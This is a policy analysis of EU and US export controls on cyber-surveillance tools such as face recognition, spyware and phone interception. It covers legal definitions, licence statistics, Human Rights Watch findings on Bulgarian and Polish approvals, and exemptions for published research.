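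In its published proposal, the Commission still wanted a separate EU list of surveillance tools, beginning with monitoring centres and data retention systems, and the power to add to it without waiting for Wassenaar. Industry groups replied that competitors outside the EU could go on selling the same products freely. Many other countries also copy the EU list because it combines the lists of the international groups, and extra European items might confuse them. On the other side, Bromley thought Wassenaar was unlikely to add tools whose main danger was to human rights, because its members had justified earlier entries by national security. Wassenaar did add monitoring centres and digital forensics at its 2019 plenary, but it has still not added face recognition.

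Evidence of European sales grew while the EU institutions were negotiating the regulation. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a University of Amsterdam study for the Dutch foreign ministry, reports that journalists found two Dutch companies selling China's Ministry of Public Security face recognition software that could recognise emotions and ethnicity. In 2020 Amnesty International described sales of face recognition to Chinese state bodies by companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands. Campaigners wanted the new law to name such products, but the member states resisted, and the compromise of November 2020 contained neither the separate EU list nor any mention of biometric tools. The only related reference is in recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which includes "biometrics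 data" among the information that a surveillance tool might collect.

The negotiators had meanwhile changed the definition in a way that helps those who want to control face recognition. The Commission's 2016 proposal covered tools for "covert intrusion" into information systems, which describes spyware but not software that searches a police force's own recordings. The Council wanted a weaker law overall, yet its version replaced "intrusion" with "surveillance", and the final text refers to surveillance of people rather than of systems. Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-use Regulation*, call the final definition far narrower than the one the Commission and Parliament had wanted. It is narrower in that it names no technologies, but it no longer requires a tool to break into a system, so it could cover face recognition.

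### The definition, word by word

Under Article 2(20), a dual-use item counts as a cyber-surveillance item if its maker "specially designed" it for the "covert" surveillance of "natural persons". It must do this by collecting data from information and telecommunication systems, or by monitoring, extracting or analysing such data. The Council of the European Union approved guidelines on these terms in October 2024, three years after the regulation took effect. The Commission issued them as a recommendation, which does not bind national authorities or courts.

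The Council reads "specially designed" to mean that the maker developed the product mainly, though not necessarily only, for covert surveillance. Products for billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition, even if a customer could use them to spy. Van Daalen and colleagues had proposed an easier test, under which it would be enough for the design to include particular features for covert surveillance. They would have used European courts' rulings on surveillance to identify these features, asking how sensitive the data are, whether the tool can watch people indiscriminately and whether it works automatically. A general face-matching program sold to both banks and police could qualify under their test, but it probably fails the Council's, because its main purpose is to match faces for anyone who needs it.

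"Covert" is harder to interpret. The Council generally treats surveillance as covert when people cannot readily perceive it and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Surveillance by equipment in a public place can also count, notably when somebody diverts the data to purposes unknown to the people concerned. Overall, the Council asks whether a person could objectively expect to be under surveillance.

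"Natural persons" are living human beings, so software that monitors a pipeline or a factory does not qualify. A product needs only one of the four abilities, so software that analyses data collected by others can be a cyber-surveillance item. Information and telecommunication systems include almost anything that processes or transmits information electronically.

The last of these terms explains why the Council excludes cameras that film public places. They collect images from the street, not from an information system. Once the footage is on a server, however, software that searches it is analysing data from such a system. The Council gives this example and adds that a whole installation of cameras and artificial intelligence could be a cyber-surveillance item even though the cameras alone are not. So face and emotion recognition are back in EU export law as possible unlisted items. The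 Council warns that these technologies have many other uses and do not qualify automatically, and that even software that analyses stored video needs a careful check of whether its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance.

SIPRI doubts that the usual police product would meet the test for covert surveillance. Many of the most worrying uses of biometric tools rely on footage from visible cameras, which is hard to call covert. A US proposal of July 2024 would have avoided this question by adding facial recognition tools to the national control list, but it is unclear whether it became a rule.

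### Who has to act, and how sure they must be

A product that meets the definition needs a licence under Article 5 only if there is a link to internal repression or to serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The article sets different standards of certainty for governments and companies.

| Provision | Who must recognise the risk | How certain they must be | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
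| Article 5(1) | The licensing authority | The item is or may be intended for such a use | The exporter needs a licence once the authority has informed it |
| Article 5(2) | The exporter | It is aware, from its own checks, that the item is intended for such a use | It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| Article 5(3), if a state adopts it | The exporter | It has grounds for suspecting that the item is or may be intended for such a use | It must apply for a licence |

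The authority can act when misuse is only a possibility, but it first has to learn of the sale, and companies have no general duty to report sales of unlisted products. A company has to act only if it has what the Council calls "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, and a theoretical risk is not enough. The Council adds that exporters cannot be passive and have to take steps to find out about such misuse. It encourages them to examine what the product can do, who will receive it and how that customer means to use it, and to look for red flags, which are unusual circumstances that suggest an improper buyer or use.

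Van Daalen and colleagues wanted considerably more. They read the due diligence duty as requiring a full human rights impact assessment, and they wanted companies to record their reasons for deciding that a product is not a cyber-surveillance item. Without that record, an authority that later questions a sale would struggle to tell whether the company misclassified the product by mistake or to avoid the rules. But many exporters are small, and industry groups argued during the negotiations that routine human rights assessments would be too much for them.

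Article 5(3) lets a member state require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect misuse. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), published in May, lists nine states that use it: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Belgium uses it in part, in Flanders and Wallonia. The other 17, including Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, do not. Of the three countries in Amnesty's report on sales to China, only Sweden is on the list.

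The count may even be too high, because the provision that Bulgaria reported merely repeats that a licence is required when the conditions of the EU articles are met, and does not mention suspicion. More states, fifteen in all, apply the suspicion standard under the parallel rule for unlisted items that might contribute to weapons or reach an embargoed army. They include Austria, Finland and the Czech Republic, which do not apply it to surveillance. Those three governments evidently think companies can cope with the standard, so they must have another reason for not extending it, perhaps the vague definition of a cyber-surveillance item.

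### Making a national decision European

A state that requires a licence under Article 5 must tell the others, which have 30 working days to review the case and can extend this by up to 30 more. If all of them agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item in the EU's Official Journal, with the destinations where appropriate. Bromley and Brockmann point out that this gives every member state a veto, and that nothing formally links the published items to Annex I. The procedure replaced the list that the Commission had wanted to manage itself. Like Wassenaar, it requires unanimity, but among 27 states instead of 42. The governments must also consider proposing such items to the international export control groups. If a company's product is among the published items, that is a red flag.

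Under Article 9, a member state may ban the export of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The item need not be covert or specially designed for surveillance. According to SIPRI, Germany and Spain have put data retention systems on their national lists. Under Article 10, another member state can then require a licence for the same item if it informs the exporter that the intended use raises concerns about security or human rights. A government that wanted to control exports of face search software could therefore put it on a national list and avoid the argument over whether it is "covert". Its own companies might lose sales to competitors elsewhere in the EU, which is why many governments prefer to act together.

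### How an authority decides

When an export needs a licence, Article 15 requires the national authority to consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the item will be diverted to someone else. It covers human rights by referring to the EU's Common Position on arms exports. The Common Position requires governments to refuse a licence for weapons if there is a clear risk of internal repression, but Article 15 requires them only to take such considerations into account for dual-use items.

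The Commission's 2016 proposal would have listed respect for human rights in the destination country among the licensing criteria. The Parliament's foreign affairs committee wanted authorities to refuse a licence whenever the destination's laws lacked adequate safeguards against serious abuse. Bromley and Brockmann note that the negotiators instead left the criteria unchanged and added a sentence to the preamble saying authorities "should consider in particular" the risk of repression. As a result, two authorities can lawfully reach opposite decisions on the same buyer. SIPRI adds that the guide to the Common Position deals with military equipment, so it doesn't help authorities judge whether a buyer has used surveillance tools properly in the past, which matters a great deal here.

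Article 16 makes these differences harder for companies to exploit. An authority that refuses a licence must notify the others. The refusal stays valid until it is revoked and must be reviewed every three years. Before another authority decides on an essentially identical sale to the same buyer, it must consult the one that refused. The second authority can still grant the licence, but it must explain why.

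Article 26 requires the Commission to publish each year the number of applications to export cyber-surveillance items, by item, issuing state and destination, and the decisions on them. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) counts 320 such applications in 2024. Governments may withhold details to protect commercial secrets or national security.

### Selling face search for city cameras

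Suppose a company in Rotterdam sells face search software to the interior ministry of a country outside the EU. The ministry has 5,000 cameras above streets and squares and keeps their footage for 30 days. When an officer uploads a photograph, the software lists every time and place where that face appeared. The ministry's police have a record of detaining people for attending peaceful protests.

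The company first checks Annex I. Its software does not intercept phones, monitor a national internet link, break into devices or search data that a telephone company has handed over, so none of the surveillance entries applies. Strong encryption could bring the product under a different entry, as happened with a British spyware product before 2013. The authority would then examine the whole sale, including the human rights risk, because of the encryption rather than the face recognition. If the buyer were in a country such as Belarus, Iran or Venezuela, EU sanctions on surveillance equipment might also apply. In this example, neither the encryption entry nor the sanctions apply.

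The software meets most of the definition. It analyses data about people, taken from the ministry's servers, which are an information system. The company built it for police who want to trace a person's movements, so surveillance was its main purpose. The remaining question is whether the surveillance is covert.

Whether facial recognition on public cameras counts as covert surveillance depends on how broadly the term is read. On a narrow reading it does not, because the cameras are in plain view, passers-by know that they are being filmed, and anyone who objects can take another street. On a broader reading it does, because a person who sees a camera that apparently watches traffic or deters thieves has no way of knowing that an officer may search a month of footage for her face because she went to a vigil. The Council's remark about data diverted to other purposes and its example of software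 that analyses stored images support the broader reading, while SIPRI's doubt supports the narrow one. The broader reading seems to fit better with a law meant to prevent repression, but a company that followed the narrow one could defend its choice.

If the ministry put up signs announcing face recognition on every corner, the surveillance would no longer be secret, and the software might fall outside Article 5. Yet the signs could frighten even more people away from protests. "Specially designed" also concerns what the company intended when it built the product, while whether people know about the system depends on what the ministry tells them. The same software could go to a city that puts up signs and to one that does not, and the company may not know which kind of customer it has.

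If the company concludes that its product is not covert, it can end its assessment there, and Article 5 does not require it to explain its reasoning to anyone. If it concludes that the product is covert, it then considers the buyer, and several of the Council's red flags apply. A similar product has been misused, since Moscow's police used face recognition to find and detain protesters. The customer is also part of a government with a history of repression. A sales brochure that promised to identify people "without their knowledge" would be another red flag.

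Red flags are reasons to investigate, but they do not amount to knowledge. If the ministry's tender asks for software to identify participants in "unauthorised gatherings", and the country's courts routinely jail people for attending them, the company knows enough that it must notify the Dutch authority, which can require a licence. If the tender mentions only missing children and stolen cars, the company has grounds for suspicion but probably no positive knowledge. The Netherlands does not use Article 5(3), which lets member states require a licence on suspicion, so the company may ship the software unless the authority has told it to get a licence. The same company in Denmark would have to apply for one, because Denmark does use Article 5(3).

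Suppose the Dutch authority does require a licence and refuses it. If a Danish competitor then applies to sell the same system, the two authorities will consult each other. But a competitor in a country whose authority reads "covert" narrowly may not need to apply, in which case no consultation takes place. EU law would also still allow European engineers to train the ministry's officers to use a face search system bought elsewhere, because the regulation's controls on technical assistance cover weapons and certain military uses, not repression.

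### What may change

The Commission can amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international export control groups or by treaty. In a 2024 White Paper, it proposed using this power for items on which the groups had failed to reach a decision, and it first did so in the September 2025 update. The European Commission's *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026) describes these additions as based on commitments that member states made, as members of Wassenaar, to control additional items uniformly. This approach is more modest than the separate list the Commission wanted in 2016, because governments must commit first. It could also put face search on the EU list if member states agreed to control it.

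The Commission has also begun to evaluate the regulation. Article 26 requires a review of the whole law between September 2026 and September 2028, and a review of Article 5 at some point after September 2024. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* invited comments on the whole law until 11 September 2026. It lists questions for the evaluation, including whether the regulation has prevented the spread of weapons of mass destruction, protected fundamental rights, kept burdens on legitimate trade low and helped European companies to compete.

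Companies that commented on a 2023 draft of the guidelines asked for case studies of products that might need a licence, but the final version does not include them. SIPRI recommends developing some, real or fictional, with governments and campaign groups. Face search would be a good first case, since governments would have to choose between the readings of "covert". Governments could also remove "covert" from Article 2(20) and rely on the other conditions, which would still exclude products with no surveillance purpose and sales with no link to repression. That would need a new law and the consent of Parliament and a Council whose members spent years resisting a wider definition, so clearer guidelines are more likely.

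## Have the controls kept surveillance tools from repressive governments?

Export controls have not reliably kept surveillance tools from repressive governments. European governments have approved most applications to export these tools, including sales to states that have spied on their critics. They have also refused some sales and probably discouraged others. It is unclear how many sales the controls prevented, because governments publish little about what they license and refused buyers do not disclose whether they bought elsewhere.

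### What the licence figures show

Bromley and Maletta compiled the EU's licence figures for 2015 to 2022. The table below adds figures for 2022 from the European Commission and for 2023 and 2024 from its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The licence totals up to 2020 are sums of the figures for each kind of tool. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the total number of licences and refusals.

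| Year | Phone interception | Spyware | Other tools | Licences | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 7 | 10 | 115 | – | – |
| 2016 | 111 | 25 | 3 | 139 | 17 | 11% |
| 2017 | 168 | 16 | 8 | 192 | 34 | 15% |
| 2018 | 127 | 13 | 20 | 160 | – | – |
| 2019 | 31 | 8 | 5 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 24 | 10 | 3 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 96 | 11 | 8 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 216* | 20* | 52* | 224 | 37 | 14% |
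| 2023 | – | – | – | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 233* | 18* | 69* | 293 | 13 | 4% |

Figures with an asterisk are applications, and a dash marks a missing figure. In 2024 companies applied to sell to 71 destinations.

Refusals fell from 81 in 2019 to 13 in 2024, while licences rose more than sixfold. Governments may have become more lenient, or companies may have stopped applying to sell to the worst buyers. The set of reporting countries may have changed too. The Commission warns that the 2022 data are difficult to compare with earlier years because it collected them by a new method.

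Refusal rates also vary by product. In 2017, the one year for which Bromley and Maletta give refusals by type of tool, governments refused 13 of 29 spyware exports, or 45%, but only 20 of 188 exports of phone interception equipment, or 11%. Phone interception makes up most of the applications, so it largely determines the overall rate, which can hide a high refusal rate for spyware.

EU governments refuse exports of surveillance tools at a higher rate than exports of other dual-use items. In 2024 they refused 487 exports of other dual-use items and granted 18,549 individual licences for them, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. The 2022 rate, calculated the same way, was 4.5%, against 14% for surveillance tools. The refusal rate for surveillance tools was therefore about three times the rate for other dual-use items in 2022, but less than twice that rate in 2024.

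Refusals are a poor measure of scrutiny, whether they rise or fall. The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s approach to export controls of dual-use items* (2025) treated rising licences and refusals for dual-use goods in 2022 as a sign of increased scrutiny. By that reasoning, scrutiny of surveillance exports would have declined since then.

### Why a low refusal rate proves little

A strict export authority and a lax one can publish almost the same refusal rate. Suppose exporters in each country would like to make 100 sales, 30 of them to abusive police forces. If the authority is known to be strict, exporters might drop 28 of the 30 and apply for the remaining 72 sales. The authority refuses the two bad ones, a rate of 2.8%, and no abusive force gets anything. In the lax country, exporters apply for all 100 sales and the authority refuses three of the 30 bad ones, a rate of 3%,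 so 27 abusive forces get what they wanted.

The figures also omit sales that needed no licence. Bromley and Maletta found only two applications or licences for forensic tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them. Il Sole 24 Ore reports no applications in 2024. One likely reason is that many products fall just short of the technical description on the control list.

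The Swedish company MSAB, for example, makes equipment that gets past a phone's passcode and copies its messages, photographs and location history. *Looking the Other Way* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) cites trade data showing that MSAB has exported these devices to India every year since 2023. The Swedish licensing authority told Human Rights Watch that the devices may fall outside the controls because a tool counts as a cyber-surveillance item only if it is specially designed for covert surveillance. By that reasoning, the surveillance statistics would omit the devices even if some of them needed a licence as forensic tools, because the entry for forensic tools does not require them to be covert.

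The EU's rule for unlisted surveillance tools was meant to close such gaps. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta knew of no report that a government had used the rule to require a licence, or that a company had come forward under it. Some companies may have dropped a sale after asking for informal advice, but that would not appear in any statistics.

The reporting also has gaps. Only 14 EU member states supplied surveillance figures for 2022, and only 14 did for 2023. Sweden withheld its 2022 applications and licences from the Commission, citing secrecy. The United States has the most known makers of surveillance tools, 35 of the 188 on SIPRI's map, but its published licence reports are not detailed enough to distinguish these tools from other exports. A law signed in August 2025 requires a fuller yearly report to Congress, but the public will see only its aggregate statistics.

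A licence doesn't show that a company delivered anything, and one licence may cover a single device or a national system. It would help most to know which tools governments approved for which buyers.

### Bulgaria, Poland and the requests for records

Human Rights Watch tried to find this out between November 2024 and February 2026. It sent freedom of information requests to the licensing authorities of all 27 member states and to the Commission, asking for the figures that states report to it. Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden sent data. Eight authorities in seven other countries said they had reported no surveillance exports in the previous five years. The other 12 requests failed. France did not reply, and Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain were among those that refused.

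The Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to respond, then sent refusals that repeated its suggested wording almost exactly. The Dutch authority refused even though its ministry publishes a version of the figures on its website. The Commission also rejected its own request, partly on the ground that states had sent the data through an encrypted system. That is a weak reason, since encrypting data in transit does not determine whether the public may see them afterwards.

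Bulgaria sent data on approvals rather than applications. The data show that in 2022 it approved exports of spyware, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan, whose government regularly arrests journalists and activists. Researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and civil society. Between 2020 and 2023 Bulgaria also approved surveillance exports to more than a dozen other countries, including Uganda, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The Bulgarian ministry told Human Rights Watch that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on abuses, but it would not discuss Azerbaijan, citing commercial secrecy.

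Poland approved the sale of phone interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Its ministry said that several agencies examine the risk of human rights violations and that in this case "no such risk was identified". Yet Human Rights Watch reports that Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish authorities may have had reassuring information about the buyer, whose name is not in the data, but they did not mention any.

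More detailed records followed in June, when Human Rights Watch (2026) reported on one-year licences that Bulgaria granted between 2018 and 2023 to Circles, a company affiliated with NSO. The licences covered buyers in 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, El Salvador, Jordan, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Among the buyers were intelligence services, police forces, military bodies and private companies.

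The records describe four products. Landmark gathers the locations of mobile phone users for intelligence work. VOLE intercepts a target's calls remotely, most likely by exploiting SS7, the system phone companies use to exchange information about calls and subscribers. Saphire can have a phone operator give a device a new internet address, probably so that the customer can intercept its traffic. Pixcell is a line of IMSI catchers. To check the documents, Human Rights Watch examined their metadata and matched their export codes with those in records it had received officially.

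This is much better evidence than the EU totals because it connects a named company with particular products and buyers. It shows that Bulgaria resembled the lax country in the example above, at least for some customers, because exporters applied to sell to governments with bad records and the authority approved their applications. Licences from before September 2021 fell under the older regulation, so they do not count against the 2021 reform, but the approvals for Azerbaijan in 2022 and Rwanda in 2023 do. Circles did not answer questions about whether it had delivered its products, and neither set of records identifies anyone whom police tracked with them.

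It is harder to judge how typical Bulgaria and Poland are, because their figures were available while several of the biggest exporters kept theirs secret. Greece, for example, reportedly admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar.

### The dispute over published data

Human Rights Watch blames the Commission for much of the secrecy. The annual report that the 2021 regulation requires is supposed to cover surveillance exports by item, issuing state and destination. But under the data collection guidelines the Commission issued in January 2024, states list items in one spreadsheet and destinations in another, and report approvals and refusals only as totals.

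Suppose a country reports four applications for phone interception equipment and two for spyware. It separately reports three applications for Norway and three for Azerbaijan. Azerbaijan's three could include both spyware applications, one or neither. If the country also reports five approvals and one refusal, a reader can't tell which application it refused. Poland's data didn't have this problem because all of Poland's applications were for one kind of equipment and Poland refused none, so every destination listed must have received approval for that equipment.

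According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the Commission says it does not publish more detailed figures because few companies exported such items when it drew up the guidelines, and more detail might reveal who they were. The guidelines add that figures combining items with destinations could undercut governments that refuse sales. The Commission also says that member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions. After the May report, a spokesperson said that the Commission attached great importance to the issue and that the EU had significantly strengthened its controls, according to The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026).

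Confidentiality is a problem in small countries. SIPRI's map shows only one maker of surveillance tools in each of Austria, Croatia, Luxembourg and Slovenia, so a detailed entry from any of them would all but identify the seller. The argument is much weaker for Germany, with 15 makers, or Italy, with 13. Switzerland has only six, yet it publishes dual-use data in enough detail to identify both licences and refusals for surveillance tools. Britain does so for licences. Human Rights Watch notes that the spreadsheets it received contained no company names or technical details.

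States alone are responsible for individual licences, but the Commission wrote the guidelines and can change them without a new law. It could do so during its evaluation of the regulation. The public could comment on that evaluation until 15 October 2026, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*.

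### Where a refused buyer can go

Refusing an export licence keeps a tool from a police force only if nobody else will supply it. SIPRI's map suggests that most buyers have alternatives. Of its 188 companies, 58 are in the EU, including 13 of the 48 makers of phone interception equipment and 16 of the 43 makers of spyware. If all 27 EU governments turned down a buyer, any of the 35 makers of phone interception equipment elsewhere could still ask its own government for a licence, or sell without one where no control applied.

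Most of those governments do have controls, but the bigger weakness is that each decides for itself which sales to license. Wassenaar members tell one another when they refuse to license a sale of dual-use items to a non-member, but another member may still approve it. Only the EU requires its members' authorities to consult the one that refused before they license an essentially identical sale.

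SIPRI's map is probably least complete where controls are weakest. It shows no Chinese maker of internet surveillance systems, although Geedge Networks appears to be one; SIPRI either missed the company or counted it under another heading. China applies neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU list, so a government that wants nationwide internet monitoring has at least one supplier that European refusals do not affect. The licence figures do not name refused buyers, so they cannot show whether any government turned to Geedge because a European authority had blocked a sale.

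Companies can also move to avoid controls. After Wassenaar members agreed to control spyware, the maker of FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in countries outside the Arrangement. Privacy International, a London campaign group, reported in 2014 that surveillance companies were leaving Switzerland, which had begun to look more closely at their exports. The following year the Swiss government ordered authorities to refuse exports of internet and phone surveillance tools if there is reason to believe the recipient will use them for repression. This is much firmer than the EU rule, which requires authorities to consider repression but not to refuse.

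Companies can also move within the EU. Circles began in Cyprus and is now based in Bulgaria. SIPRI's map places each company in the country of its main production. Neither Bulgaria nor Poland appears on it, yet both licensed surveillance exports, so a company can evidently get licences in a country where it has little manufacturing.

Relocation is a known risk of export controls, but Bromley and Maletta say that other companies stayed and tried to comply. One European maker of internet monitoring systems saw some benefit in being subject to controls, because it could hope for more political and economic support from its government. A company that sells to police forces around the world may value a respectable home country more than it fears an occasional licence refusal.

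Some sales escape the controls even when the seller doesn't relocate, as with the unlicensed forensic tools reported in Myanmar. Hackers for hire can break into a target's email for a foreign government and deliver only what they find. If no controlled software crosses a border, they may not need an export licence. Since 2015, Germany has controlled technical support for surveillance tools already sold abroad, but the EU regulation has no equivalent.

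### What the controls have achieved

The most useful result of licensing so far may be the records it creates of products, buyers and intended uses. Human Rights Watch could identify Circles' customers because Bulgaria required licences and kept them. For tools that need no licence, such as some of MSAB's devices, researchers had to buy or find commercial trade data, which show less about the buyer.

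Governments can also act on the records, and they refused 269 surveillance exports in the eight years for which figures exist. Each refusal at least delayed a sale or forced the buyer to look elsewhere.

A buyer refused spyware across the EU can still approach 27 known makers elsewhere, and a buyer refused phone interception equipment can approach 35. But India, Israel and Italy have 25 of the 43 known spyware makers, so an agreement among their governments would affect more than half of them.

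Prosecutions are the weakest part of the record. EU states reported 110 infringements of dual-use export rules and imposed 30 penalties in 2022, 192 infringements and 122 penalties in 2023, and 270 infringements and 144 penalties in 2024. These figures cover all dual-use goods, from machine tools to chemicals, so they do not show whether anyone was punished over a surveillance tool.

The criminal cases that Human Rights Watch describes rest on grounds other than export controls. A Paris court indicted four executives of Amesys, later called Nexa Technologies, in 2021 for complicity in torture in Libya and Egypt. They deny the charges, and the cases continue. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Tal Dilian, a founder of both Circles and Intellexa, over the use of Intellexa's spyware against Greek journalists, politicians and others. He has said he is appealing.

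Licensing authorities are cautious partly because a refused company can often go to court. The government may then have to show a risk that the buyer would use the product in a serious violation. Bromley and Maletta note that this is harder for surveillance tools than for weapons, because the link to the injury is less direct. An intercepted call, for example, may only tell the police where to find a protester.

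### Acting against the company

The US Entity List restricts a company's access to American supplies but not its sales, so it works by making its products harder to build and the company riskier to do business with.

The October 2019 listing of SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua had limited effects. American sales to China's surveillance industry slowed and MIT reconsidered its partnership with SenseTime, but two months later Dahua was still describing its warnings to police about Uyghurs. The listing probably raised these companies' costs but did not take away their main customer, the Chinese state.

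NSO Group was more vulnerable. The United States listed it in November 2021, together with another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, and companies in Russia and Singapore. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit US controls and sanctions with a significant impact on the companies they targeted, and they cite a 2022 Bloomberg report on the drastic measures NSO was taking to survive. NSO later tried to get off the list, which suggests that the listing was still hurting it, but the US government reportedly refused in May 2025.

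NSO faced other pressures besides the listing. A 2023 executive order restricted US agencies' purchases of commercial spyware, and in December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking 1,400 WhatsApp users. Bromley and Maletta think the measures had more effect in combination, so it is hard to say what the listing achieved alone. NSO was probably also easier to hurt than Hikvision because it sells mainly to foreign governments, some of which care what the US government thinks.

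US listings do not bind other governments, so NSO's listing in November 2021 would not by itself have stopped Bulgaria from licensing exports to the company. The Bulgarian records include licences for Circles to export to NSO and its parent company in Israel, but Human Rights Watch does not say whether any were granted after the listing.

Intellexa's companies are spread over several countries, which complicates export controls. In July 2023 the United States added four related companies, in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary, to its Entity List. In 2024 it imposed financial sanctions on people and companies connected with the group, including Dilian. Sanctions on a person still apply if he opens a new company elsewhere, while an Entity List entry for his old company may not cover the new one.

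The EU has mostly relied on sanctions against particular countries. Since 2011 it has restricted exports of internet and telephone monitoring equipment to Iran, Syria, Myanmar, Venezuela, Belarus and Russia. The list of restricted equipment appears to cover every kind of tool on SIPRI's map, including lawful interception systems, which have no Wassenaar entry of their own. These restrictions leave national licensing offices less discretion, but they need the agreement of all member states, and none applies to Azerbaijan, Rwanda or the United Arab Emirates.

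## Do export controls reach published papers, datasets and open weights?

Export licensing depends on a supplier and a customer whom an authority can examine. A research group that posts its work online has no particular customer, and export law mostly does not restrict it. Few entries on the control lists cover the general methods that vision and language researchers publish, and even controlled know-how and software are exempt once anyone can obtain them. The group may still need a licence to send unpublished work to one company, or to help that company build on public work.

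### What the lists exempt

Control lists cover goods, software and "technology", which in export law means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use listed goods. Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) limit the controls on software and technology. The General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, programs that shops sell to anyone, and the minimum code needed to install or repair an item that already has an export licence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the EU list that year, repeats both notes almost word for word.

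Both lists define "in the public domain" as "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyrighted work can qualify, so the phrase doesn't mean what it does in copyright law. Basic scientific research is work that seeks knowledge of fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exemption for basic research covers technology but not software, so a group that wants to share listed code has to rely on the public-domain exemption.

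The notes don't give reasons, but the practical one is that a licence cannot keep a program from a police force that can download it. Universities also work by sharing results. The preamble to the European Union's dual-use regulation cites their "general commitment to the free exchange of ideas" as one reason export control is difficult for them, and calls for a common approach to both exemptions as far as possible.

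Most research needs no exemption from export controls because it does not count as listed technology. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for universities and research institutes, explains that information counts as listed technology only if it is peculiarly responsible for a listed level of performance or function. For example, one entry covers chips that convert signals with a resolution of at least 16 bits and a speed above 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach the speed but not the resolution needs no licence. By the same reasoning, a paper on indexing intercepted emails by name would probably not count as technology for the internet surveillance entry, because that entry also requires a system to map people's contacts.

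The guidance gives a rough test for basic research based on the nine technology readiness levels, a scale NASA devised to describe how close an idea is to practical use. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally qualify, levels 3 and 4 need individual judgement, and anything higher does not. Industry funding counts against a project, especially if the sponsor can review or delay publication. A model that tracks pedestrians on footage from real cameras would probably fail this test, so its makers could not call it basic research if it were ever added to the control list.

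### When work becomes public

American and European rules differ on when a work becomes public. With a few exceptions, the US Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published, unclassified technology or software. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, work counts as published if someone posts it on a public website, or sends a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of making it public if they accept it. Under an older set of official answers, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a scientist needs no licence to send a paper on controlled research to a foreign journal for publication, because the regulations do not cover technology that "is made public by the transaction in question".

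Under the European Commission's guidance, material is exempt from export controls only if it is already in the public domain. An intention to publish is not enough, and releasing listed software or technology without a licence could break the law. This applies to drafts, raw data and student theses. In the Commission's example, a researcher wants to publish an article containing listed technology for signal analysers in an American journal. A general licence would let her send that technology to the United States, but she cannot use it because she knows that people everywhere will read the article. The Commission advises her to contact her national authority about removing the controlled passages, restricting access to them or applying for an individual licence. HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), written for British universities, also warns that an intention to publish does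 not put research in the public domain.

The European Commission reads the exemption as protecting later users more than the original author. Someone who posts listed software illegally commits a violation, but the Commission does not blame a researcher who then builds that software into new work.

The exemption also depends on how a group shares its work. The group may charge a fee or ask people to register, as long as anyone can pay or register, but the work is not in the public domain if the group decides on each request individually. A dataset would therefore lose the exemption under the case-by-case review that Peng and colleagues recommend for riskier datasets. This doesn't affect face photographs now, because no control-list entry covers them. If governments did list such data, an American group that vetted every applicant could need licences to share it with foreign applicants, while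 a group that let anyone download it would need none.

### Encryption, the exception

The United States made an exception for encryption software and controlled its export even after publication. This software was on the US Munitions List, which covers military items, until the mid-1990s, when it moved to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use items in line with an executive order of 15 November 1996. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still included official questions and answers on publication, but stated that they did not apply to the transferred encryption software, including its source code. A cryptographer who wanted to publish a program therefore could not rely on the answer that allowed other scientists to send their papers abroad.

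The government loosened this control but did not remove it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) changed the rules for some published programs in object code, the form that a computer runs. By 2016, a standing exception in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 CFR 740.13* (2016), allowed exports of publicly available encryption source code and the matching object code. The current § 734.7 still subjects published encryption software to the regulations, except for publicly available object code whose source code meets certain conditions.

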